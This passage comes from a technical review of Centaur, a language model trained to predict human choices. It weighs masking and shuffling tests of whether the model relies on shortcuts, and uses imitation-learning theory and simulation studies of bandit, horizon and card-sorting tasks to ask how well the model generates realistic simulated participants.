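Deleting the stimuli and feedback removes both their content and the layout they create. To separate the two, Oh and Gobet added a condition that replaces the content with vague placeholders. In the weather task, for example, a participant sees "card 1, card 2", presses S for fine weather, and learns that this was correct. In the masked version, the participant sees "some cards", presses S, and "Feedback is given". This keeps the layout, but nothing in the text links a card to the weather. A final condition removes these lines too, leaving only the choices and a list of the permitted responses.

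They applied these conditions to 32 of the experiments in Psych-101. Most memory tasks were unsuitable, because changing "APPLE" to "a word" removes the very thing that the participant has to recall. For the 27 experiments with a fixed number of options k, they measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − NLL with the altered prompt) / (ln k − NLL with the original prompt).

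An R of 1 means the model lost nothing, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. Averaged over Oh and Gobet's eight main fine-tuned models, R was 1.00 with the original prompt, 0.84 without the instruction, −0.12 with the content masked as well, and −0.26 with only the choice history. All eight models showed the same order. Oh and Gobet attribute 12.5% of the total loss to the instruction, 75.7% to the content of the stimuli and feedback, and 11.7% to the layout. They reject both forms of the shortcut hypothesis.

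Removing the instruction worsens predictions only slightly, which agrees with what Liu and Ding found. The effect is small because the trials that follow usually reveal the rules, and because a session average gives the first response, where the instruction matters most, the same weight as the hundredth. The effect is larger in some tasks. In a task about navigating a subway network, removing the instruction raised Centaur's score from 1.16 to 1.46, not far from the 1.61 expected from guessing.

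The negative values are harder to explain. A forecaster who merely lacks information can spread the probability evenly over the options, which gives an R of 0. To do worse, a model has to put its probability in the wrong place. Oh and Gobet also ran these conditions on Centaur, and its scores on individual tasks show where this happens (NLL, lower is better):

| Task | Whole transcript | No instruction | Content masked | History only | Cognitive model | Guessing |
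|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Choices between gambles (choices13k) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Iowa gambling task | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| Product choice from expert ratings | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Two-step task (one version) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Probabilistic instrumental learning | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2.07 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

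(The cognitive model's score for the two-step task is an average over three versions.)

In the product task, Centaur does slightly worse than guessing when the ratings are masked, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that has lost necessary information. In the two-step task, however, a score of 1.18 means that Centaur gave the actual choice a typical probability of only 0.31, while guessing between the two options would give 0.5.

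One likely cause is that the masked prompts are unlike anything in the training data. Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may treat a placeholder such as "some points" as a real value. In four experiments, their models predicted people better when the prompt contained less text. In the table, for example, Centaur does worse on the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw from four decks of cards, when the instruction is masked than when both the instruction and the payoffs are masked.

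Masking can also hide which keys are available. In one task, "You can choose between option T and option L" becomes "You can choose between options". This may also have happened in the instrumental learning task, where people learn which of two symbols gives the better reward. Centaur's score of 2.07 there is almost exactly ln 8, the score for guessing among eight keys. That would fit a session that used several pairs of keys in turn, with masked text that no longer showed which pair was available. The model would then need the content of the stimuli only to identify the permitted answers, which has little to do with how people choose.

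These cases have a large effect on the average. Centaur's mean R, calculated from the table's source, is about −0.2 both with the content masked and with the choice history alone. It is negative because of very low values in five tasks: three versions of the two-step task, the instrumental learning task, and a bandit task whose payoffs change. Centaur's median R with the content masked is 0.48, so in a typical task it keeps nearly half of its advantage over guessing when it can't see any stimulus values or payoffs. With the choice history alone, the median is 0.24. The smaller models show a similar pattern. With only the choice history, they stayed at or above chance in 20 of the 26 tasks that Oh and Gobet plot, which don't include the instrumental learning task.

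The 75.7% also depends on the order of removal. Oh and Gobet always removed the instruction first, then the content, then the layout, and kept the choice history throughout. In the example of the two experts, this procedure would attribute the entire loss to the ratings, while removing the choice history first would attribute all of it to the history. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much the content matters compared with the history.

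A cleaner test would be to train a second model on transcripts that contain only choices and compare its score with that of a model trained on whole transcripts. Both models would see prompts in the format they were trained on, so the difference in scores would estimate how much the rest of the transcript improves predictions over the choice history alone. Oh and Gobet trained their smallest Qwen3 model in four hours on a single graphics processor, so the experiment would need little compute.

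### Shuffling the trials

A model can use the content of earlier trials and still treat their order as meaningful when it isn't. To test for this, Oh and Gobet took a trial, shuffled the trials before it 50 times, and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied.

Oh and Gobet used two experiments to test whether the order of earlier trials affects the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the odd-one-out task, with 768 participants, the program draws each set of three objects independently and gives no feedback, so the order of the earlier sets should not matter. Changing it barely changed the predictions. In the intertemporal choice task, with 1,295 participants, each offer depends on the previous answer, and the predictions did change with the order. Oh and Gobet regard this as the correct behaviour and conclude that the models adapt their use of information to the task.

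The contrast between the two tasks rules out a single crude strategy, such as always favouring the last key pressed, because that would make predictions vary in both. Each result alone is weaker evidence, since a model that ignored all the earlier trials would also have passed the odd-one-out test.

A good forecaster also probably should not be sensitive to order in the intertemporal task. Suppose that a person's answer depends only on the current offer and on how patient they are. Refusing 60 dollars now in favour of 100 dollars in a year is then equally good evidence of patience whether it comes third or seventh. The program calculates each new offer from answers already in the transcript, so the order of the offers adds no further evidence about the person, and an ideal forecaster would make the same prediction however they were shuffled.

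Order should matter only if people's answers drift over the session or depend on the offers they have just seen. That may well be true of real participants. But the models may instead have learned what a typical sequence of offers looks like, and lost accuracy when shuffling disrupted it. That would be closer to the surface regularity the critics have in mind. The variance alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing predictions from the original and shuffled orders wouldn't be enough either, because a model that had only learned typical sequences would also predict better with the original order.

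### How much of the hypothesis survives

The strong form is false, and the best evidence against it comes from unaltered transcripts of the odd-one-out task. In this task, a person's earlier answers contain almost no information about which of three new objects they will pick. Yet Oh and Gobet's eight main models score between 0.79 and 0.82, where guessing scores 1.10, so they must be using the objects. The weak form also fails on this task, because the layout of the transcript is the same for every set of three.

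Xie and Zhu's claim of degree holds up much better, though the support for it varies widely between tasks. Given only the choice history, Centaur keeps about 59% of its advantage over guessing in the two-armed bandit, 87% in the Iowa gambling task, and none in the product task. In choices13k, it beats the cognitive model without seeing the gambles. Participants there respond to the same gamble several times in a row, so their last answer is a strong clue to the next. Because the masked prompts are unfamiliar to Centaur, these percentages probably understate how much the choice history could contribute.

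A model that clearly uses the stimuli may still respond to them differently from people. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) gives two examples from the method behind the first CENTaUR, a regression on the activations of an unchanged language model. They show what can go wrong in general but do not test the 2025 model.

In the first example, Schlegelmilch and Dome predicted people's brain activity over 150 trials of a choice task from prompts that contained only the trial number, such as "This is trial 1". On randomly held-out trials, the predictions had a median correlation of about 0.6 with the measured activity. With no information about the task, the method had picked up only the similarity in activity between neighbouring trials. When they instead held out the most extreme values of brain activity, the correlation fell to zero.

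The second example used the horizon task, where the main finding is that people explore more on their first free choice when they have six choices left than when they have only one. The prompts included the number of choices left and the earlier payoffs, and the fitted model correctly predicted 72% of held-out choices. But it strongly overestimated the difference in exploration between the two conditions. A masking test that removed the number of choices left from the prompt would presumably have made the predictions worse, showing that the model used this information. To find out whether the model used it as people do, a researcher has to compare the predicted effect of changing the number of choices left with the effect in real participants.

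## When a model that predicts choices can also generate them

A poor forecast on trial 10 can affect the rest of the session in open-loop simulation, but in one-step prediction it has no effect on the forecast for trial 11. Binz and colleagues describe simulation as arguably a much stronger test than prediction. The test would be redundant for a perfect predictor, because elementary probability theory implies that sampling from it one choice at a time gives a perfect simulation. When a good predictor simulates badly, its predictions must be imperfect, or its choices must not have been sampled from them one at a time, or both.

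### From single choices to whole sessions

Suppose 70% of people press B first, and 80% of those people press B again. Then 56% of people start with two Bs. A simulation that draws B with probability 0.7 and, after a B, draws B again with probability 0.8 also starts with two Bs 56% of the time. The same reasoning works for any number of choices:

P(c_1, …, c_T) = P(c_1) × P(c_2 | c_1) × … × P(c_T | c_1, …, c_{T−1}).

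By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a session is the product of the probabilities of its successive choices, each conditioned on what came before. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so adding up a model's NLL over a session gives minus the log of the probability of the entire session. As Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, training a model to predict each next token is therefore the same objective as fitting the distribution of whole sequences. Centaur's training loss, which is applied to human responses, is thus already a loss on whole trajectories of responses.

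Most experiments also have payoffs or other feedback f. If h_t is everything in the transcript before choice t, then

P(session) = Π_t p(c_t | h_t) × q(f_t | h_t, c_t).

In a simulation, the language model supplies p and a separate program supplies q. For the simulated sessions to be distributed like the human ones, four things have to be true:

- The model's forecasts match human frequencies after every history that the simulation reaches, and not merely on average across histories.
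- The training data cover those histories, since otherwise nothing keeps the forecasts accurate there.
- The transcript leaves out nothing that would link people's choices to the outcomes they get.
- The program samples from the forecasts exactly as they are.

Exact sampling is the easiest premise to satisfy, but mistakes can seriously distort the simulated choices. Suppose the model forecasts a 90% chance that a person repeats the last choice. At a temperature of 0.5 this becomes 98.8%, so a simulated person who should switch about once in 10 trials switches about once in 82. Namazova and colleagues therefore sampled at temperature 1. The other premises are harder to check, and a good NLL on real transcripts is weaker evidence for them than one might expect.

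### A good score from repeating the last choice

In a reversal learning task, a participant chooses between two machines on each of 100 trials. The first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after trial 50 these rates swap without warning. People switch to the other machine some trials later. Namazova and colleagues, following earlier work by Palminteri and colleagues, compare people's choices with those generated by a simple rule, which repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability regardless of the payoffs.

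If a person switches machines on 10% of trials, a rule that always assigns probability 0.9 to repeating the previous choice has an NLL of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33 nats, less than half the 0.69 nats for guessing. The rule is also perfectly calibrated, because it predicts a repeat with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time.

Now let the rule play alone. If it starts on the first machine, the probability that it chooses that machine on trial t is

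1/2 + 1/2 × 0.8^(t−1).

This probability is 0.90 on trial 2, 0.57 on trial 10 and practically 0.50 by trial 50. The formula does not include the payoffs, so the reversal does not change these values. A single run stays on one machine for ten trials on average before switching to the other, and the timing of the switch is unrelated to which machine is paying.

How much better a forecaster could do depends on why the person switches. Suppose they switch after 2% of wins and 25% of losses, and nothing else affects their choice. Before the reversal, they settle into choosing the better machine on 76% of trials and switching on almost exactly 10%. By the fourth trial after the reversal, they are more likely than not to be on the machine that now pays better. The best possible forecaster, which uses the last payoff, scores 0.26 nats on this person. The repetition rule scores 0.32, so it captures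 about 85% of the possible improvement over guessing even though it ignores the last payoff, which is the only thing that makes the person adapt.

The rule fails because its forecasts are right on average but wrong after particular histories. It should forecast a 98% chance of repeating the last choice after a win and a 75% chance after a loss. A researcher who compared only the number of switches would find that the simulated participants matched the real ones, but the two differ in when they switch and how often they win. The rule wins half the time, while the person wins about 65% of the time.

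Some psychologists routinely simulate their candidate models and reject those that can't produce the effect under study, however well they fit the data. They call this model falsification. For example, *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD* ran its models through a virtual experiment with 144 cues to see whether the models would reproduce the fall in unwanted memories that participants had shown over four blocks.

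### How small errors add up

The repetition rule scores only about 0.065 nats per choice worse than the perfect forecast. Over 100 choices the difference adds up to about 6.5 nats, so the real session is typically over 600 times as probable under the true process as under the rule.

The general formula follows from the chain rule. Let p be the human frequencies and p̂ the model's forecasts. Then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human and the simulated trajectories, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is

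D = Σ_t E[ Σ_c p(c | h_t) ln( p(c | h_t) / p̂(c | h_t) ) ],

where the expectation E runs over the histories that people produce. The inner sum is the model's error on a single choice, the part of the NLL that remains after subtracting the entropy of the choices. The payoff terms cancel as long as the same program generates them in both cases.

An error of 0.02 nats per choice changes the typical probability of the actual choice by only 2%, but over 300 choices it adds up to 6 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 400 to 1. Without the noise ceiling, nobody can tell whether Centaur's error per choice is above or below 0.02 nats.

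A researcher cannot tell from a large total excess NLL how the simulated choices will differ from people's. Suppose people press B with probability 0.7 on every trial, and a model forecasts 0.6. Its excess NLL is about 0.02 nats per choice. Over 300 trials, its simulated participants press B 180 times on average, while people average 210, a difference of nearly four standard deviations. Another model forecasts 0.6 on odd trials and 0.8 on even ones. Its excess NLL is slightly higher, at 0.025 nats per choice, but its simulated participants average 210 presses, the same as people. The second model is therefore the better simulator for a study of the total number of presses, despite its worse NLL.

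Guaranteeing that the two distributions closely agree on every possible statistic requires a very small D. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(D/2). When D is 6 nats, this bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. For the bound to guarantee that every difference is within ten percentage points, D must be no more than 0.02 nats for the whole session, or about 0.00007 nats per choice over 300 choices. No published comparison of these models comes near that precision. It is more practical to choose the statistics that matter for a given study and compare them directly.

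### Histories that no participant produced

The formula for D averages over histories that people produced, but a simulation can produce other histories. The same problem arises in imitation learning, where researchers train a program to copy an expert, such as a driver, from recordings of what the expert did in each situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that ordinary supervised training ignores how the program's own actions determine the situations it meets next. If the program lets the car drift slightly towards the edge of the road, the car is soon in a position that a good driver never gets into, and the recordings contain no example of how to get back.

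The cost can grow with the square of the session length. If a program errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, then over T steps alone it can make as many as T²ε mistakes, according to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They cite a sequence prediction problem where the expected number of mistakes is

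T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this gives about 29 mistakes, whereas a program that received the correct history at each step would make one. The formula contains the same kind of shrinking power as the repetition rule because, in both cases, an early error carries over to later steps until another error undoes it.

Suppose a model's predicted probabilities are exact, except that on every trial it gives a probability of 0.001 to a key that no participant ever presses. This raises its average loss by 0.001 nats per choice, a difference that rounding would hide in any published score. When the model simulates participants, 26% of 300-choice sessions will contain at least one such press. The transcript then contains a line unlike anything in the training data, and the model may recover on the next trial or keep pressing the key. Testing its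 next-choice predictions on human transcripts can't show which will happen, because those transcripts never contain the stray press.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The program acts, the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains on these answers along with the original recordings. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the program's errors within a few steps. Psych-101 contains only recordings, so nobody can ask its participants what they would have done after a history they never had.

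### What log-loss training guarantees

The quadratic bound was for a long time the standard reason to distrust programs that learn from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic for programs trained with the log loss, which is the loss used for language models. Under certain conditions, their guarantee does not get worse with the length of the session at all:

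H² ≤ 2 ln(|Π| / δ) / n.

H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true distributions of trajectories, another measure of how much they differ. |Π| is the number of candidate models that training could select, n is the number of recorded sessions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The right-hand side does not include the number of steps.

The older analysis estimated the error rate at a single step and then multiplied it by all the errors that could follow. Foster and colleagues instead consider the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a session. Until their first disagreement, the two have been through the same situations. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the probability of any disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions. Their analysis counts a session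 with one disagreement as a complete loss, so later errors can't make it worse.

People do not always do the same thing in the same situation. For such experts, the guaranteed gap in expected payoff shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many sessions instead of twice as many. Here n is the number of sessions, not choices, so long sessions do not make up for a small number of participants, at least under this guarantee. Psych-101 has only about 376 sessions per experiment.

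The main condition is that one of the candidate models is exactly right. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) removed that condition in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and showed that the error can again grow with sequence length, T. They constructed problems in which one candidate has a squared Hellinger distance from the truth of at most ε², but next-token training selects another, for which this distance grows in proportion to ε²T until it reaches a maximum. They also proved that any objective that sums a loss over single steps has this weakness. Other estimators avoid it in principle, but they require too much computation to be practical.

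Xu and colleagues reply that the growth comes from the choice of Hellinger distance. Log loss minimises KL divergence, and by that measure the trained model's error is at most slightly above the best candidate's, plus a term for limited data that grows roughly as T/n. The factor multiplying the best candidate's error does not depend on the session length.

Both results are correct, and they disagree less than they seem to. A constant factor means that training chooses nearly the best candidate by KL divergence, but even the best candidate may simulate long sessions poorly, because its divergence adds up over the steps. If it loses 0.02 nats on every choice, its divergence is 6 nats after 300 choices and 12 after 600. Rohatgi and colleagues ask whether another candidate, with a worse KL divergence, would have produced more accurate trajectories. Their question is more relevant to someone who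 wants synthetic participants.

No one knows whether Centaur's candidates include the true process, and it would be surprising if they did, because training adjusts only a small set of adapter weights. The theorems also assume that training finds the best fit to the data and that the simulated sessions come from the same experiments as the recordings. So they guarantee nothing for new experiments, where researchers would most like to use simulation.

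A researcher who wants to simulate people at their best faces a further complication. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study recordings of an expert whose action has a fixed chance of being replaced by noise at each step. If a program learns only from such recordings, the number of sessions it needs to match the expert without the noise can grow exponentially with session length. For example, if participants' attention lapses on 5% of trials and they press a random key, only about one 100-trial session in 170 will show a participant who was attentive throughout. The growth becomes polynomial if the program can act and query the noisy expert in the situations it reaches.

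Most uses of synthetic participants, though, aim to simulate people as they are, so the model should reproduce their lapses too. The exponential penalty arises only when a researcher trains a model on distracted participants and hopes to simulate careful ones.

Evidence from ordinary text suggests that large language models do drift. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) compares the uncertainty of a model's forecasts early and late in the text it generates. This uncertainty should stay level in a well-calibrated model, but it did not in GPT-2 or an older type of network. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses averages from 5,000 generated texts and 5,000 human texts for each model and dataset. The models' log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their forecasts on their own text rose. On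 two of the three datasets, Wikipedia articles and short stories, this entropy rose about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones.

The same comparison would take little compute to run on a model of choices. At each trial, the researcher averages the entropy of the model's forecasts across simulated sessions and compares the average with the model's NLL on real participants at that trial. If the simulation is faithful, the two agree, though both can change over trials because people often become more predictable as they learn. However, agreement doesn't show that the simulation is faithful. The repetition rule's forecasts have an entropy of 0.33 nats on every trial it simulates, the same as its NLL on the person who switches a tenth of the time, yet the rule never responds to the reversal.

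### Hidden types of participant

Exact sampling reproduces the mix of people correctly, even though transcripts reveal very little about who the participant is. The model is therefore not limited to simulating an average person.

Suppose that half of a population presses B on 90% of trials, the other half presses B on 10%, and there is no feedback. Before the first choice, the right forecast for B is 0.5. If the first choice is B, the probability that the person is a B-presser rises to 0.9, and the forecast for B on the second choice is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. After three Bs, the odds that the person is a B-presser are 729 to 1, and the forecast is just under 0.9. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note in *Shaking the foundations* that when hidden variables govern a sequence, predicting each item from the ones before it amounts to this kind of Bayesian updating, even though the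 model never represents the types explicitly.

Sampling from these forecasts generates a simulated participant's choices. The first draw is B with probability 0.5. If it is B, the next forecast is 0.82, and after a few more draws the session has nearly always settled into one of the two patterns. The early draws set the participant's type by chance, without a program assigning it at the start, and they produce the types in the right proportions. For example, the first two draws are both B with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, which is also the population's rate, 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01. After 100 trials, about half of the simulated participants will have pressed B around 90 times and the other half around 10 times.

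A model that predicts choices can generate realistic ones only if its forecasts draw on the whole choice history. In this population, people repeat their last choice 82% of the time, so a model that uses only the last choice will forecast a repeat with probability 0.82. Its NLL is 0.47, well below the 0.69 for guessing. But its simulated participants keep switching between the two keys, and most of them press B between 30 and 70 times, which real participants almost never do. The average is still 50, so comparing averages would miss the problem. It therefore matters that Binz and colleagues looked at the spread of strategies in Centaur's simulations as well as the mean.

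### When a guess counts as knowledge

In the two-type population, the model treats its own sampled choices as evidence about the participant. This is harmless because the type affects only the choices. Ortega and colleagues show what happens when the hidden variable also affects the outcomes.

The smallest example from Ortega and colleagues has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert is told where the prize is and opens that box every time. The records contain the choices and outcomes but not what the expert was told. A model trained on these records correctly gives each box a one-half chance of being opened and, once it sees which box the expert opens, correctly predicts a prize with certainty. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random but still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability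 is one half. It predicts the outcome of its own random guess as if an informed person had made the choice, an error Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

The mistake is in how the model updates. Let θ be the hidden location, a the choice and f the outcome. For someone watching the expert, the right probabilities are

P(θ | a, f) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(f | θ, a).

For someone who made the choice without knowing θ, the middle factor has to go:

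P(θ | do(a), f) ∝ P(θ) × P(f | θ, a).

The notation do(a), from the theory of causation, means that a came from outside the process that normally produces it. The outcome then still provides information about θ, but the choice does not. A trained predictor gives only probabilities that treat the choices as the participant's own, because the participant made the choices in every transcript it was trained on.

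Ortega and colleagues show the effect over a whole session, using a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, picks it with probability 0.6, and picks each of the others with probability 0.1. They let the exact predictor of this expert's choices make the choices itself in three runs of twenty rounds. In one run, arm 1 was the best, but the predictor chose arm 3 in nineteen rounds and won only five times. In another it found the best arm, and in the last it mostly chose arm 2.

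The predictor sticks with a losing arm because it treats its own choice of the arm as stronger evidence than the loss. Each choice of an arm counts 6 to 1 in favour of that arm being the best, because the expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and any particular other arm with 0.1. A loss counts 3 to 1 against. Together they count 2 to 1 in favour, so choosing an arm and losing leaves the predictor more confident in it than before. This reasoning is sound when the choices are the expert's, because an expert who keeps choosing arm 3 probably knows it is the best. But the predictor's own choices don't come from knowing the best arm. Ortega and colleagues also ran a version that does not treat its own choices as evidence. It explored more and had mostly settled on the best arm by the end of all three runs.

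This predictor was exactly right about the expert at every step, so its NLL could not have been lower and more data would not have helped. In the product formula for a session, the forecasts p were correct, but the outcomes in the simulation had a different distribution q. When the expert chose arm 3, it was usually the best arm, but in the simulation the program had already fixed the best arm independently of the model's choices.

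Participants in an ordinary bandit experiment do not know which machine is best, so a complete transcript should not create this problem. It arises when participants learned something relevant that the transcript omits. For example, they may have had practice rounds with the same machines, or seen a picture that the transcript describes only briefly. Psychologists simulating an experiment should check for such gaps, particularly where the transcripts shorten or simplify the original procedure. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the observations reveal the hidden variable quickly. In the five-armed bandit, a single payoff is weak evidence of which arm is best compared with a choice. If the best arm always paid and the others never did, the first loss would rule out the chosen arm.

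Even with a complete transcript, a model can fail in the same way if it makes too little use of the feedback. A model that neglects the payoffs and infers from a run of Bs that B pays well can still predict people well. When it plays alone, though, a run of Bs may have come from a few chance draws, and the model will keep choosing B as if the run still showed that B pays well. The dispute over shortcuts therefore matters in practice, because the more a model's accuracy depends on the choice history alone, the less that accuracy indicates how the model will behave in a simulation. Better training can fix this version of the problem, because the payoffs are in the transcript for the model to learn from.

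When the transcript is incomplete, recordings are not enough. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose, continuing the session from its choice, and training it on what an informed expert would have chosen next. They leave open how to do this without access to the expert. Psychologists may be better placed than most, because they can recruit new participants and control what happens to them. In the horizon task, the program already dictates the first four choices of every game before participants choose freely. An experimenter could draw these forced choices from a model, let a participant experience the outcomes, and record what the participant does next. The forced choices would carry no information about what the participant knew, and the free choices would show how people respond to histories that the model produces. However, people may treat a forced choice differently from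 one of their own, and a model trained on these sessions could learn that difference too.

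## What happens when the model plays the participant alone

Binz and colleagues ran Centaur alone in three experiments. Two were the horizon task and the two-step task, which are standard tests of how people explore and plan. The third was a social game in which players predict what others will do. For each experiment, they compared the same statistics in simulated and real sessions, and they concluded that Centaur generates meaningful behaviour even when its earlier choices are not replaced with a real participant's. Other researchers have since simulated more experiments and examined the horizon task again using a different statistic, and their results were less favourable.

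### Exploring and planning

After the four dictated choices in each game of the horizon task, participants have either one free choice or six, and they know in advance which it will be. With one choice left, learning more about a machine has no use, so the best plan is to take the one that looks better. With six left, trying the less familiar machine can be worthwhile, because participants can keep choosing it if it turns out to be better. People explore more on their first free choice in long games than in short ones, and this difference is the horizon effect.

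Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with people on average reward and on the information bonus, a parameter for how strongly a player favours the machine they know less about. Centaur's average reward was 54.12 points (standard deviation 2.89), and people's was 52.78 (standard deviation 2.90). Centaur's information bonus values were similar to people's, whereas many other language models show no preference for the less familiar machine.

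To show that the rewards were comparable, they used an equivalence test, in which a low p-value is evidence that a difference is smaller than a chosen limit. They set the limit at 3 points and got a p-value of 0.02. That limit is generous because 3 points is slightly more than one standard deviation of the human scores. With enough data, even a simulator whose average session outscored five people in six could have passed. The observed difference was 1.34 points, nearly half a standard deviation. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to almost 3.

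In the spaceship version of the two-step task, ship V usually flies to planet M and ship F to planet S. Suppose V lands on S instead, and an alien there gives the player treasure. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will take V again, which psychologists call model-free learning. In model-based learning, the player considers the usual routes and takes F, because it is more likely to reach S. From a session of such choices, a researcher can estimate how much a player relies on each kind of learning.

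The human estimates form two peaks, and so do Centaur's. Some simulated sessions were purely model-free, some purely model-based, and some a mixture. This match is better evidence than the average reward, because the task was designed to measure learning style, and a simulator that played the same compromise strategy in every session would produce one peak in the middle. But Binz and colleagues only plot the two distributions and don't measure how close they are. Both tasks were in the training data, so the simulations provide little evidence about new experiments.

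A model may not need training on participants' choices to match them well on this task. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task's structure, retrieved from documents, without fine-tuning them on the task. These models' behavioural fit was comparable to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

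### After the machines swap

Namazova and colleagues chose tasks in which a good simulation has to show a particular pattern over time. The first was the reversal task, where the 80% and 20% machines swap after trial 50. The researchers ran each model 32 times with different random seeds and recorded how often it chose the machine that was better at first.

Centaur's preference for that machine fell only slightly after the swap, and the runs varied widely. In some, it settled on the first machine after a few trials and kept choosing it. In others, it chose each machine about half the time, with no visible response to the payoffs. Namazova and colleagues plot a selection of runs and do not say how many of the 32 failed in either way. The larger Llama model predicted choices less well than Centaur, but when it played alone, its pattern of switching between machines was much closer to the reference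 data than Centaur's.

Staying put is what one would expect from a model that takes its own run of choices as a sign that the machine pays well. However, the reference data did not come from people. Namazova and colleagues generated them with a Rescorla–Wagner learner that had a learning rate of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2.5. The learner's values always lie between 0 and 1, so it never chooses its preferred machine with a probability above

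1/(1 + e^−2.5) = 0.92.

It would therefore stay on one machine for 90 trials in a row less than once in a thousand sessions. Real people who have found a machine that wins four times in five may stay on it much more consistently, at least until the swap. The comparison of predictions has the same weakness, because the model was trained to predict people but is scored on how well it predicts a formula.

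Even so, a player who never leaves the first machine loses about 40 of the last 50 trials. Few attentive participants would stay with it that long, though we would need a human sample to know how few. The unusual design may also have made the task harder for Centaur. The reversal experiment in Psych-101 has several swaps per session, while this task has a single swap after a long stable period and a prompt that follows the ordinary two-machine bandit tasks.

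The comparison with Llama is hard to interpret because it is unclear which Llama models were used. The main text by Namazova and colleagues describes them as base models, but the supplement says they were the post-trained Instruct versions. If the supplement is right, the models differ in two ways, because Centaur was trained on participants' choices and the Llama models were trained to be good assistants. An assistant that tries to win points should switch when a machine stops giving them, whether or not people do. The result therefore does not show that training on human choices made Llama worse at playing the game. Testing that would require running the base model that Centaur was built from.

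### Two verdicts on the horizon task

Namazova and colleagues also simulated the horizon task, this time with real data from 31 participants. They ran Centaur through the same games and calculated how often it chose the machine with the higher true average. People choose that machine less often at the start of long games than of short ones, because they are exploring, and then more often as they use what they have learned. Centaur's choices showed neither this difference between long and short games nor a comparable rise over the six free choices.

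This result and the one from Binz and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose that, on the first free choice, the better-looking machine gives 55 points on average and the less familiar one gives 50. People try the less familiar machine 20% of the time in short games and 40% in long ones, so they earn 54 and 53 points, or 53.5 overall. A simulator that tries it 30% of the time in every game also earns 53.5, so it matches people's average reward without showing any horizon effect.

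The information bonus could hide the same failure. It measures a preference for the less familiar machine, and the horizon effect is the change in that preference between short and long games. Binz and colleagues plot one bonus per session, so a simulator with the same moderate preference in both game lengths could match people on this measure too.

Predictive accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. In the tests by Namazova and colleagues, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a learning rule with three parameters: a learning rate, a sensitivity and a starting value. None of these depends on how many choices are left, so given the same payoffs, the rule makes the same forecast in a short game as in a long one. It therefore can't produce a horizon effect on the first free choice. If such a rule predicts about as well as Centaur, the effect the task was built to detect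 contributes very little to predictive accuracy.

The rate of best choices, which Namazova and colleagues used, also has a drawback, because it doesn't distinguish deliberate exploration from carelessness. Either can make a player miss the better machine. A flat curve shows that something is wrong with the simulation, but not whether Centaur explores too much, too little or at random. Estimating the information bonus separately for short and long games in the same simulated sessions would answer that, and would also show whether the two groups disagree about Centaur's behaviour or only measured different parts of it.

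### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

The third experiment was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. After each card, participants are told "REPEAT" if they sorted by the right category and "SWITCH" if they did not. The two characteristic mistakes are perseveration errors, where the participant sticks with a category after being told to switch, and set-loss errors, where the participant abandons one after being told to repeat.

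Namazova and colleagues used data from 375 undergraduates and ran the simulations on the card sequences of the 20% of participants they had held out. Centaur was less accurate than people and made substantially more errors of both kinds. A four-parameter model, fitted to the other 80%, came closer to human behaviour than Centaur did.

Centaur's excess of both perseveration and set-loss errors suggests that its choices depend too little on the feedback. If it only repeated its choices too often, it would make extra perseveration errors but should make fewer set-loss errors. A player who ignored the feedback entirely and picked a category at random would stick with the wrong one a third of the time and abandon the right one two-thirds of the time.

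The small model was built for this task, but that advantage doesn't explain away Centaur's errors, because Namazova and colleagues also compared Centaur with the participants themselves. Of their three experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of a failure on unfamiliar material, and the horizon task gives the clearest evidence on familiar material. Three experiments are a small sample of what Centaur is supposed to simulate, and all three test how players learn from feedback. They don't test, for example, choices between described gambles, where the next choice need not depend on feedback.

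### Digits and milliseconds

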